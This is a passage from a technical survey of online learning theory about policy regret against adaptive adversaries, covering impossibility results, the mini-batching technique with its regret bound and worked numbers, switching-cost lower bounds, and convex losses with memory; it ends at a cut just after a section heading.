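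Value-stability is also not sufficient when the list of possible environments is uncountable. Ryabko and Hutter consider an agent that must predict the next symbol of an arbitrary fixed sequence. Past errors do no lasting harm, but every deterministic policy is always wrong on some sequence. Policy regret avoids this difficulty because it compares the learner only with the $K$ policies that repeat a single action, not with a policy that knows the sequence.

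Arora and colleagues note that bounded memory serves much the same purpose as fast recovery. If an adversary has memory $m$, repeating an action for $m$ rounds removes all influence of earlier choices, with a loss of at most $m$. Under this stronger assumption, they get a practical algorithm and a bound for any finite number of rounds, whereas Ryabko and Hutter's policy is computationally intractable and their guarantee holds only in the long run.

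### Partners that forgive too slowly

Economists reached a similar negative result for repeated games. In *On the Impossibility of Regret Minimization in Repeated Games*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) criticised external regret for ignoring opponents' responses. But they added that counting the responses doesn't help much, because players then aren't guaranteed zero regret in the long run. The journal version, *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012), assumes only that at least one player is slightly responsive. The result can't apply to external regret as defined here, because Hedge keeps that low even against responsive opponents. It also doesn't mean that regret is unavoidable against every responsive opponent, since always one-boxing against the copying predictor has a policy regret of 0.

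Loftin and Oliehoek ask whether a learner can succeed if its partner always forgives eventually. They call a partner open-ended if a learner that commits to a given expert gets the same long-run average payoff whenever it commits and whatever happened earlier. Flexibility also limits how long the payoff takes to approach that average, while open-endedness allows the delay to grow without limit as the game goes on.

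They consider the weaker condition because flexibility excludes some ordinary learning methods. In fictitious play, a player chooses the best reply to the other player's past frequencies of play. Suppose a partner with the payoffs in the table above uses fictitious play, and the learner has played $a^1$ for $n$ rounds. If the learner switches to $a^2$, the partner keeps playing $b^1$ until $a^2$ becomes the more frequent action. The learner earns 0 for about $n$ rounds before it starts to earn 2, so the longer it has played $a^1$, the longer it takes to find out what $a^2$ is worth.

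Loftin and Oliehoek prove that open-endedness is not enough. In their game, both players choose one of $N$ actions, and the learner gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. For every learner, some open-ended partner makes its long-run average fall short of the best repeated action's by at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is at least 3 and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions, the shortfall is about 0.32 per round.

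The partner's strategy in the proof depends on whether the learner ever settles on one action. If it does, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, then picks an action $e$ that the learner had at most a $1/N$ chance of settling on. From then on, the partner matches $e$ if the learner's previous action was $e$, and otherwise keeps playing at random. A learner that has settled on another action earns only $1/N$ per round on average and never observes that repeating $e$ would earn 1.

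If the learner never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long the learner will stay with its current action and plays at random for at least that long before starting to match. The learner nearly always moves on too soon, although committing to any action would have earned it 1 per round in the long run. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm fails in this way because the partner can always wait longer than the current phase.

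A learner may also decide at random whether it ever settles. Loftin and Oliehoek cover this case by choosing whichever of the two partners does more damage, but that partner's strategy may then be uncomputable. They leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

Another response is to lower the benchmark. Ryabko and Hutter define a worst-case value, the best long-run average that remains achievable after any history, and prove that an agent can reach it under conditions similar to value-stability. Against the adversary that punishes a first move, the best achievable result after the worst history is a loss of 1 per round, so every learner meets this standard. Loftin and Oliehoek define a similar measure, open-ended regret, but their impossibility result still applies, because no history permanently lowers the payoff achievable with an open-ended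 partner.

### Is bounded memory necessary?

Bounded memory is sufficient but not necessary for low policy regret. It is sufficient because a learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds until its earlier actions no longer affect the loss. To see that it isn't necessary, suppose an adversary adds 1/2 to the current loss if the learner played a certain action one round ago, 1/4 if it did so two rounds ago, and so on, halving each time. The loss depends on the whole history, so the memory is unbounded, but when the learner repeats an action for $s$ rounds, its earlier history changes the average loss by at most $2/s$. This adversary is flexible, so de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm learns to do as well as the best repeated action.

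Flexibility isn't necessary either. An oblivious adversary may assign an action a loss of 0 for 10 rounds, 1 for the next 100, 0 for the next 1,000 and so on, so the action's average loss never converges. EXP3 still has low policy regret, because policy regret equals external regret against oblivious adversaries. Ryabko and Hutter describe finding necessary and sufficient conditions in their own setting as an open problem.

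In a repeated game, regret also depends on whose actions the opponent remembers. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) constructs an opponent that remembers only the last round but still causes linear regret, because it remembers its own move as well as the learner's. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two extra moves, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and opens with one of them. In round 2, it copies the learner's first move if it opened with $M_1$ and plays the opposite if it opened with $M_2$. From then on, it repeats its own previous move.

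The learner's first move decides whether the opponent cooperates or defects for the rest of the game. The opponent knows the learner's algorithm and chooses which first move triggers defection, so that permanent defection is at least as likely as permanent cooperation. With losses between 0 and 1, the learner then loses at least 0.375 per round in expectation from round 2 on, whereas repeating the right action from the start would have limited the loss to at most 0.25 per round. This opponent doesn't have bounded memory in the sense that Arora and colleagues require, because the loss in round 1,000, as a function of the learner's actions alone, still depends on the action in round 1.

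## How does a learner succeed when the adversary's memory is bounded?

Against an adversary with memory $m$, a learner can remove the effect of its earlier actions by repeating one action for $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues use this fact in a general technique called mini-batching, which takes an algorithm with low external regret and makes each of its decisions last for a whole block of rounds. The resulting algorithm has low policy regret.

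### The algorithm

The learner needs a base learner, such as EXP3, and a block length $\tau$. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw one action from the base learner.
2. Play that action for $\tau$ rounds, whatever losses it brings.
3. Average the $\tau$ losses and report this single number to the base learner as the action's loss.
4. Let the base learner update its probabilities once.

The base learner treats each block as a single round, so it makes only $J = \lfloor T/\tau \rfloor$ decisions, with up to $\tau - 1$ rounds left over at the end. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) lets the base learner choose afresh in each leftover round, whereas Arora and colleagues keep one last action throughout. Either way, these rounds add less than $\tau$ to the regret.

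Averaging over a block has the same effect as the long phases in de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, with blocks of 47 rounds, cooperating for a whole block averages at least 2.94 points per round and defecting at most 1.09, whatever the learner did in the previous block. A base learner therefore learns to cooperate if it keeps its external regret low over blocks.

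### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the base learner's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$ against every adaptive adversary, where $R$ never decreases as $J$ grows. Arora and colleagues prove that if the adversary has memory $m$ and $\tau > m$, the mini-batched learner's policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

For the proof, let $Z_j$ be the action held in block $j$, and let $\hat f_j(Z_1,\ldots,Z_j)$ be the average loss in that block. The base learner's guarantee applies to these averages, so for every action $y$

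$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\hat f_j(Z_1,\ldots,Z_j) - \hat f_j(Z_1,\ldots,Z_{j-1},y)\Big)\right] \le R(J).$$

Multiplying both sides by $\tau$ turns the averages into totals. The first term becomes the learner's actual loss over the $J$ blocks. The second becomes the loss of a hybrid comparator, which starts each block from the learner's history and then plays $y$ for $\tau$ rounds. The learner therefore loses at most $\tau R(J)$ more than the hybrid.

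Policy regret instead uses a comparator that has played $y$ since the first round. From round $m+1$ of each block onwards, the hybrid and this comparator have both played $y$ in the current round and the $m$ before it, so an adversary with memory $m$ must assign them the same loss. Their losses can differ only in the first $m$ rounds of each block, by at most 1 per round. Over all $J$ blocks, the hybrid's loss therefore exceeds the comparator's by at most $Jm \le Tm/\tau$. Adding $\tau$ for the leftover rounds completes the proof.

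Against tit-for-tat, the hybrid gives the wrong payoff only in the first round of a block. In that round, a defector earns 5 if the earlier play was cooperative, but 1 if it has always defected.

Arora and colleagues point out that the base learner only needs a guarantee against adversaries with memory 1, rather than every adaptive adversary. Each block is longer than the adversary's memory, so its average loss depends only on the action held in that block and the one held in the block before.

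The comparison between the hybrid and the true comparator also holds for every sequence of draws, not just on average. So if a base learner's external regret is low with high probability, the policy regret of its mini-batched version is too. EXP3 doesn't offer this guarantee, because its regret can be linear with a constant probability even though its expected regret is nearly optimal, as Lee, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Bias no more*. Their own algorithm for a finite set of actions raises an action's learning rate whenever its probability falls below a threshold, so it detects sooner when a rarely chosen action has started to do well. Its regret bound matches the high-probability bound for EXP3.P up to logarithmic factors.

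### Choosing the block length

Longer blocks reduce the number of misjudged rounds but leave the base learner with fewer decisions from which to learn. Suppose $R(J) = CJ^q$ for some constant $C$ and some $q$ between 0 and 1. The first two terms of the bound are then

$$C\,T^q\,\tau^{1-q} + \frac{Tm}{\tau}.$$

The first term grows with $\tau$ and the second shrinks. Setting $\tau = C^{-1/(2-q)}\,T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$ makes both of them grow as $T^{1/(2-q)}$, and their sum becomes

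$$(m+1)\,C^{1/(2-q)}\,T^{1/(2-q)}.$$

The exponent $1/(2-q)$ is below 1 whenever $q$ is below 1, so sublinear external regret always becomes sublinear policy regret, though with a larger exponent. For EXP3, $q = 1/2$ and the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

Arora and colleagues use a bound of $\sqrt{7JK\ln K}$ for EXP3. With two actions, $C^2 = 14 \ln 2$, or about 9.7. For a game of 1,000,000 rounds, the block length is $(9.7)^{-1/3} \times 100$, or about 47. EXP3 makes about 21,300 decisions, one per block, and its external regret over them is at most about 454. Each unit of that regret counts for 47 rounds, so it contributes about 21,400 to the policy regret bound. If the adversary has memory 1, one misjudged round per block adds about 21,300. The leading term of the bound is therefore about 42,700, or 4.3 per cent of the rounds. The tighter EXP3 bound of $\sqrt{2JK\ln K}$ would give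 blocks of 71 rounds and a leading term of about 28,100.

The next table gives the leading term as a share of the rounds for other games with two actions, using the constant of 7.

| Rounds | Block length | $m=1$ | $m=5$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 42.7% | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 4.3% | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 469 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

Reducing the policy regret per round by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many for external regret. The formula for $\tau$ uses $T$, but a learner that doesn't know the game's length can start with a guess. Whenever the game runs longer than the guess, the learner doubles the guess and starts again. This multiplies the bound by a constant.

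### When the memory exceeds the block

The formula for $\tau$ doesn't use $m$, so a learner can run the algorithm without knowing the adversary's memory bound, but the guarantee still depends on $m$. If $m \geq \tau$, the hybrid comparator may never resemble the true one within a block, and the averages the base learner receives may not reflect what an action would earn if repeated forever.

Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only when the learner has cooperated in all of the previous 1,000 rounds, and defects otherwise, including throughout the first 1,000 rounds. Always cooperating for a million rounds earns 2,997,000 points. A learner with blocks of 47 rounds would have to choose cooperation in 22 consecutive blocks before the opponent cooperated. Until then, every block of cooperation averages 0 points per round and every block of defection averages 1, so EXP3 shifts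 towards defection. Even if it kept choosing by a fair coin toss, the chance of a run of 22 cooperative blocks starting at any given block would be about one in four million, and there are only about 21,300 blocks. A learner that never completes such a run earns at most 1 point per round, so its policy regret is at least 1,997,000 points.

For any fixed $m$, the blocks are long enough once $T$ is large enough. With two actions, $T$ must exceed about $9.7m^3$, and the bound falls below the trivial value of $T$ at almost the same point. Against the opponent that remembers 1,000 rounds, the game would have to last nearly ten billion rounds.

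An earlier method, from Poland and Hutter's *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (2005), gives an expert control for blocks that slowly grow without limit, so they eventually outlast any finite memory. The learner's average loss approaches its benchmark very slowly, at a rate of $t^{-1/10}$, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for mini-batched EXP3. Ignoring constants, the gap after a million rounds is 0.25 per round instead of 0.01. The benchmark is also weaker than the one in policy regret. It is what an expert could achieve by taking over in the learner's present situation, so an irreversible early mistake by the learner also lowers what the expert could achieve.

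Mini-batching can succeed against some adversaries with unlimited memory, because the proof uses bounded memory only to show that a block's earlier history changes its total loss by at most $m$. Against the adversary whose penalty for a certain action halves each round, this change is at most 2, so the bound is the same as for an adversary with memory 2.

### What it costs to explore in blocks

When a mini-batched learner tries an action that looks poor, it must keep playing it for the whole block, even after a few bad rounds. If one action always loses 1 and the other always loses 0, trying the first for a block of 47 rounds adds 47 to the total loss instead of 1.

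The learner also makes far fewer trials, so the overall increase in regret is smaller than this suggests. Over a million rounds, the external regret bound for EXP3 is about 3,100 without blocks and about 21,400 with blocks of 47 rounds, a factor of $\sqrt{47}$, or about 7, higher. Against an oblivious adversary, the blocks would bring no benefit, because there would be no reactions to wait for. De Farias and Megiddo (2004) write in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* that an algorithm must balance exploration and exploitation more carefully in a reactive environment than in an oblivious one.

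Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe a scheme with much shorter trials. It divides the game into on the order of $T^{2/3}$ epochs. In each epoch, every action gets a trial of $2(m+1)$ rounds at a randomly chosen time. The learner plays a fixed reference action for $m+1$ rounds and then the action on trial for another $m+1$. It uses only the loss from the last round of each half, since by then the adversary's memory contains only the action being played. The Hedge algorithm chooses one action for all the remaining rounds of the epoch and is updated with the trial results when the epoch ends. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues allow the general level of losses to drift over time, so the learner subtracts the reference action's loss to remove most of the drift.

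With 10,000 epochs of 100 rounds, two actions and memory 1, trials take up 8 rounds of each epoch. The learner therefore loses 2 rounds to a poor action on trial, rather than 47. But it has to test every action in every epoch, even those that have done badly, and the trials take up 80,000 rounds in all. The policy regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The learner also has to know $m$ to plan the trials.

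The danger of a long commitment is greater when blocks grow quickly. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* covers games in which the players' actions also change a hidden state. Its learner holds one policy per epoch, and the maximum length of an epoch doubles each time. Epochs can grow this quickly because the adversary reacts to the learner's recent policies by a fixed rule, which the learner can estimate using data from all the earlier epochs. The learner picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with its data. If that model is wrong, a fixed schedule could keep a bad policy in place for a number of episodes proportional to $T$. The algorithm therefore runs a statistical test after every episode and ends the epoch as soon as the data contradict the model.

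### When the learner knows the memory

A learner that knows $m$ can improve on the basic method in two ways. First, it can leave the first $m$ rounds of each block out of the average it reports to the base learner. The remaining $\tau - m$ losses depend only on the action held in the current block, so the base learner in effect faces an oblivious adversary. Any base learner with a guarantee against oblivious adversaries therefore works.

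Discarding the first $m$ rounds of each block simplifies some proofs. Feng and Loh apply mini-batching to problems in which playing one action may reveal the losses of certain others. The algorithm they use, a relative of EXP3, had regret bounds only for oblivious adversaries, so they had to extend them to adaptive adversaries before applying the theorem. Discarding those rounds would have made this step unnecessary.

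The learner still suffers the losses it leaves out of the average, so the term $Tm/\tau$ remains in the bound. The second improvement, choosing a block length that takes $m$ into account, reduces this term. For EXP3, the sum of the two main terms is smallest when $\tau$ grows as $m^{2/3}$, and the bound then grows as $m^{1/3}$ instead of $m+1$. With two actions, a million rounds and memory 10, the best block length is about 345 instead of 47, and the bound falls from 23.5 to 8.7 per cent of the rounds. The learner can use an upper limit on the adversary's memory in place of $m$, since the only harm in discarding more rounds than necessary is that the blocks are longer.

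*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* uses the same kind of warm-up at the start of each epoch. It discards $m-1$ episodes, because its $m$ includes the current policy. It also covers adversaries whose memory fades instead of ending, with a fraction $\gamma$ of their internal state carrying over from each episode to the next. A warm-up of about $\ln(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes brings this state so close to its long-run value that the difference hardly affects the regret. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T$ equal to one million episodes, the warm-up takes about 146 episodes.

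### Convex and linear problems

The theorem applies to any base learner with sublinear external regret, including learners that choose from a continuous set of actions. In bandit linear optimisation, an action is a point in a convex set, such as a way of dividing a budget, and the loss is a linear function of that point. In bandit convex optimisation, the loss is convex, so it may curve upwards but not downwards.

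In 2012, Arora and colleagues used base learners for these problems with external regret of order $J^{2/3}$ in the linear case and $J^{3/4}$ in the convex case. Mini-batching turned these into policy regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and $T^{4/5}$. For linear problems with known $m$, they could use an algorithm designed for oblivious adversaries. Its external regret of order $\sqrt{J}$ reduced the policy regret to order $T^{2/3}$, with both bounds holding up to logarithmic factors.

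Better base learners have since improved both rates. For linear problems, Lee and colleagues gave the first general and efficient algorithm with external regret of order $\sqrt{J}$ against adaptive adversaries. Combined with the theorem, this bound gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, even if the learner doesn't know $m$.

For convex problems, the first polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{J}$ appeared only in 2017, and its regret grew quickly with the dimension $d$ of the action set. Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret*, reduced the bound against adaptive adversaries to order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{J}$, up to logarithmic factors. With this bound, $C$ in the theorem is of order $d^{3/2}$. The policy regret scales with $C^{2/3}$, so it is of order $(m+1)\,d\,T^{2/3}$.

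| Problem | Policy regret in 2012, $m$ unknown | Policy regret with newer base learners | $T$ term at 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite set of actions | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000, unchanged |
| Linear | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000, down from about 31,600 |
| Convex | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000, down from about 63,100 |

For linear and convex problems, the theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one Arora and colleagues state, which is that each loss is linear or convex in the current action. When a learner holds an action, that action also affects the loss through the adversary's memory. Suppose actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is $1 - xy$, where $x$ is the previous action and $y$ the current one. This loss is linear in $y$, but a learner that holds $z$ loses $1 - z^2$ per round, which is neither linear nor convex in $z$, so the base learner's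 guarantee would not apply. For the guarantee to apply, it is enough that each loss is linear or convex in the current and remembered actions taken together.

For finite sets of actions, lower bounds rule out an exponent below 2/3 in general, but losses with more structure can allow faster learning. Researchers have shown this in control problems, where earlier actions keep affecting the system. *Optimal Rates for Bandit Nonstochastic Control* (2023) presents an algorithm that uses the structure of quadratic losses to achieve near-optimal policy regret, and *Tight Rates for Bandit Control Beyond Quadratics* (2024) considers a wider family of smooth, strongly convex losses.

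## How fast can policy regret fall?

Mini-batching keeps policy regret to order $T^{2/3}$ against adversaries with bounded memory, whereas learners achieve order $\sqrt{T}$ against oblivious adversaries. When the set of actions is finite, the $T^{2/3}$ rate is usually unavoidable against bounded-memory adversaries. The table gives the best rate any learner can guarantee, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

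| Feedback | Oblivious | Switching cost | Memory 1 | Longer bounded memory | Unbounded memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ |
| Bandit | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ |

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues established most of the results in this table in 2013, but their lower bounds of order $T^{2/3}$ needed losses that could drift outside any fixed range. For memory 1 with full information, they knew only that the rate lay between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{2/3}$. Later papers settled both points.

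### What a switch reveals

The lower bound for switching costs uses two actions, and each switch between them adds 1 to the player's loss. The adversary generates the actions' losses at random before play. Action 1's loss follows a random walk, changing each round by a random step with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Action 2's loss is always Action 1's loss plus or minus a small gap $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$. A coin toss before the first round fixes the sign for the whole game, which determines which action is better.

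A bandit learner that repeats one action sees only the steps of a random walk, which look the same whichever action is better. When it switches, the loss it sees changes by a random step plus or minus $\varepsilon$. For a million rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so one switch reveals almost nothing. After $n$ switches, the gaps add up to $0.01n$, while the random steps add up to about $\sqrt{n}$ in either direction. The learner can detect the gap only when $n$ reaches about 10,000, or $1/\varepsilon^2$ in general.

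The learner can make those switches and lose about 10,000 to them. If it makes far fewer, it can do little better than guess, so it plays the worse action about half the time and loses about $\varepsilon T/2$, or 5,000. Its regret is therefore at least roughly the smaller of $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon T/2$. A larger gap increases the loss from each mistake but makes mistakes easier to detect. The adversary does best when the two quantities are similar in size. This happens when $\varepsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$, which makes both quantities of order $T^{2/3}$. The precise theorem gives a regret of at least $T^{2/3}/40$, or 250 over a million rounds.

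With full information, the learner would see both losses after the first round and know at once which action was better. Without switching costs, a bandit learner could alternate for 10,000 rounds to detect the gap and lose only about 50 by doing so. The slow rate appears only when the learner has to switch to gain information and each switch adds to its loss. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) derives the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every pattern of feedback in which playing one action reveals the losses of certain others, including some patterns that Feng and Loh had left open.

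The proof also depends on how the losses are related over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each round's losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, a bandit learner with switching costs can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T \log\log\log T}$. The learner plays each action in one long block, drops the actions that look clearly worse, and repeats this in ever longer stages. With two actions and a million rounds, this takes five stages and at most ten switches. A long block is informative here because an action's average loss settles toward a fixed value, which never happens in a random walk.

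### Keeping losses between 0 and 1

After a million steps of size about 1, a random walk is typically about 1,000 from its starting point. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore relaxed the usual rule that losses lie in a fixed range, requiring only that losses within a round stay close together and that no action's loss changes much from one round to the next. If the walk were shrunk a thousandfold, its steps would be about 0.001, and a single switch would reveal a gap of 0.01 between actions. Independent noise would stay in range, but the learner could average it out by repeating each action.

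*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) uses a process between these extremes, called a multi-scale random walk. The value in each round equals the value in an earlier "parent" round plus a new random step. The parent's number is the round's number with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its parent is round 176, and the earlier rounds in the chain are 160, 128 and 0. The value in round 180 is therefore a sum of four steps instead of 180.

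In a game of a million rounds, each value is the sum of at most 20 steps, so steps with a standard deviation of about 0.006 keep all the losses between 0 and 1 with probability at least 5/6. The adversary raises any loss below 0 to 0 and lowers any loss above 1 to 1.

The process must also limit what each switch reveals. The learner gets information about the gap from a round only if it plays a different action from the one it played in the parent round. Over a million rounds of the multi-scale walk, a switch separates at most 20 rounds from their parents. A switch separates only one round from its parent in an ordinary random walk, and it can separate almost all of them when the noise is independent. The multi-scale walk therefore reveals somewhat more per switch than an ordinary random walk, but it stays in range.

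Dekel and colleagues conclude that a learner's regret is at least

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T}$$

for some fixed sequence of losses between 0 and 1. With two actions and a million rounds this is only about 6, so the theorem is informative about how regret grows rather than about its size in a game of that length. If each switch costs $c$ instead of 1, the bound grows as $c^{1/3}$, so an eightfold cost doubles it.

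*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) has since settled the logarithmic factor. For a fixed number of actions, the best possible regret is of order $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$, which grows slightly more slowly than the regret of mini-batching. The new algorithm compares two actions by their average losses over windows of different lengths on either side of a randomly timed switch. Ignoring constants, its regret over a million rounds is about 1,740, compared with 10,000 for mini-batching.

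The lower bound also limits how rarely a low-regret bandit learner can switch, even when switching is free. Dekel and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret is of order $T^{\alpha}$, some loss sequences force it to switch about $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times, up to logarithmic factors. EXP3 has $\alpha = 1/2$, so it can be forced to switch in a constant fraction of rounds, up to the same factors. Mini-batched EXP3 has $\alpha = 2/3$ and about $T^{2/3}$ blocks, so it switches about as rarely as a learner with its regret can.

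### Why full information stops helping

With full information, a learner can keep its regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ even if switching actions adds to its loss. The Shrinking Dartboard algorithm does this by modifying Hedge to switch actions less often. After playing action $a$ and seeing its loss $\ell_t(a)$, it keeps $a$ with probability $e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}$. Otherwise it draws a new action from Hedge's updated probabilities, which may be $a$ again.

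The learner plays each action with the same probability as Hedge in every round, so its expected loss before switching costs is the same. But it makes a new draw with probability at most $1-e^{-\eta}$ per round, which is less than $\eta$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.012, so the learner switches at most about 118 times on average. Adding this to Hedge's regret bound of 118 gives a bound of about 236 on expected regret including switching costs.

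Holding Hedge's actions for fixed blocks would also reduce switching, but with a weaker regret bound. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) calculates that drawing independently for each block gives a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ even with full information, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for this lazy sampling.

One might expect a learner that rarely switches to do equally well against any short memory, since each switch disturbs only a few rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues disproved this with an adversary that has memory 2. It takes the losses and switching charges from the bandit problem and imposes them one round late:

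$$f_t(x_{t-2},x_{t-1},x_t) = \ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) + \mathbb{1}[x_{t-1}\neq x_{t-2}].$$

The last term is 1 if the two earlier actions differ and 0 otherwise. The current action $x_t$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every action has the same loss in round $t$. Even with full information, the learner therefore sees only what a bandit learner would see. It faces the bandit problem with switching costs, and its regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

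This adversary needs memory 2 because it delays both the loss and the charge for switching. Feng and Loh found in 2018 that delaying only the loss is enough. They defined

$$f_t(x_{t-1},x_t) = \ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) + \mathbb{1}[x_t\neq x_{t-1}],$$

which has memory 1. With full information, the learner sees that repeating its previous action costs $\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})$ and that switching costs exactly 1 more. The difference is always 1, so it reveals nothing about which action has the lower underlying loss. Using the multi-scale walk for those losses, Feng and Loh prove a lower bound of $T^{2/3}/(500\log_2 T)$, which closes the last gap in the table.

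### Seeing what repetition would have cost

The learner in these examples does not know what it would have lost by repeating the other action. In *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014), Dekel, Ding and colleagues consider a third kind of feedback, counterfactual feedback, which shows the learner the entire function $f_t$ after each round, including the loss $f_t(a,\ldots,a)$ from having always played $a$. They report that, for any fixed memory, earlier work by György and Neu implies a $\sqrt{T}$ rate under this feedback.

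The lazy version of Hedge explains why. The learner updates it with the losses $f_t(a,\ldots,a)$, so Hedge's usual bound compares it with the right benchmark. Its actual loss can differ from these only in the $m$ rounds beginning with each switch. If it makes at most $\eta T$ switches on average, its policy regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta T\left(m+\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

With the best $\eta$, this bound equals $2\sqrt{(m+\tfrac{1}{2})\,T\ln K}$. For two actions, a million rounds and memory 1, it is about 2,040, compared with 28,100 for mini-batched EXP3. Even counterfactual feedback doesn't help against an adversary that punishes the first move forever, because the feedback arrives only after that move.

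For some structured losses, the learner can recover this information from ordinary feedback. In the composite losses that Dekel and colleagues study, each action has an underlying value in each round, and the learner's loss combines the values of its recent actions in a known way. Suppose the loss is the average of the previous value and the current one. If a bandit learner knows the previous value was 0.2 and its loss is now 0.3, it can calculate that the current value is 0.4. It can then feed these values to EXP3 as if the adversary were oblivious. For any fixed linear combination, similar calculations give policy regret of order $\sqrt{mTK\log K}$.

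If the loss is instead the smaller or the larger of the last two values, the rate is $T^{2/3}$ even if the learner sees the value of each action it plays. When the loss is the smaller value, the adversary can raise the value of action 1 in one round and action 2 in the next. Repeating either action gives one high value and one low value, so the loss stays low. Switching from action 1 to action 2 gives two high values, so the loss is higher. Switching from action 2 to action 1 gives two low values, but this saves almost nothing because repeating an action already gives a low loss. The adversary chooses at random which action's value to raise first, so the learner in effect incurs a switching cost about half the time it switches.

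### Convex losses that change gradually

A learner that chooses from a continuous set can change its action a little at a time. In *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage*, Anava, Hazan and Mannor (2013) use this to achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a learner that chooses points in a convex set and receives counterfactual feedback. They assume that a small change in the current or past actions causes only a small change in the loss, and that $\tilde f_t(x) = f_t(x,\ldots,x)$, the loss from always playing $x$, is convex in $x$.

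The learner applies a standard convex optimisation method to the functions $\tilde f_t$. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) splits the resulting policy regret into two parts:

$$\sum_t \Big(f_t(x_{t-m},\ldots,x_t)-\tilde f_t(x_t)\Big) + \left(\sum_t \tilde f_t(x_t)-\min_x\sum_t\tilde f_t(x)\right).$$

The first part is the error from treating the learner's recent actions as if they all equalled the current one. If the learner moves by at most about $\eta$ per round, this error is at most of order $\eta m^{3/2}$ per round. The second part is ordinary regret against an oblivious adversary, which the method guarantees is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. A step size of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ keeps both parts to order $\sqrt{T}$ for fixed $m$. If the functions $\tilde f_t$ are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, the policy regret is only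 of order $\log T$.

A variant of the copying predictor shows how small steps help. Suppose the learner chooses a probability $p_t$ of one-boxing, and the predictor fills the box with probability $p_{t-1}$. The learner's expected payoff is $10p_{t-1} + 1 - p_t$, whereas always using $p_t$ would earn $1 + 9p_t$, which is $10(p_t - p_{t-1})$ more. A learner that raises its probability from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.01 therefore earns 0.1 less per round than it would by always using its current probability, or 5 less in total. This result requires the predictor to react to the probability rather than to the learner's actual choice.

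The adversary's memory need not end after a fixed number of rounds. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (Kumar, 2022) uses an "effective memory capacity" $H_p$ to measure the maximum influence of past actions on present losses. The policy regret is of order $\sqrt{H_pT}$, and a matching lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. Changing actions slowly works here because the total influence of old actions is limited, even if it lasts indefinitely.

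More recent papers extend the method. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) allows the memory length to vary between rounds, and handles this by penalizing the learner for how far its actions move. *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (2026) treats memory of length $m$ as feedback that arrives up to $m$ rounds late, so guarantees for delayed feedback apply to memory too. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Memory and Predictions* (2026) adds constraints that the learner must satisfy over time, and finds that longer memory worsens both regret and constraint violations.

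These methods generally require more feedback than the learner's own loss. With only bandit feedback, *Tight Rates for Bandit Control Beyond Quadratics* improves the $T^{2/3}$ rate of mini-batching to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a class of curved losses. The learner updates its action only occasionally and uses the curvature to choose each new action.

### Adversaries that only count

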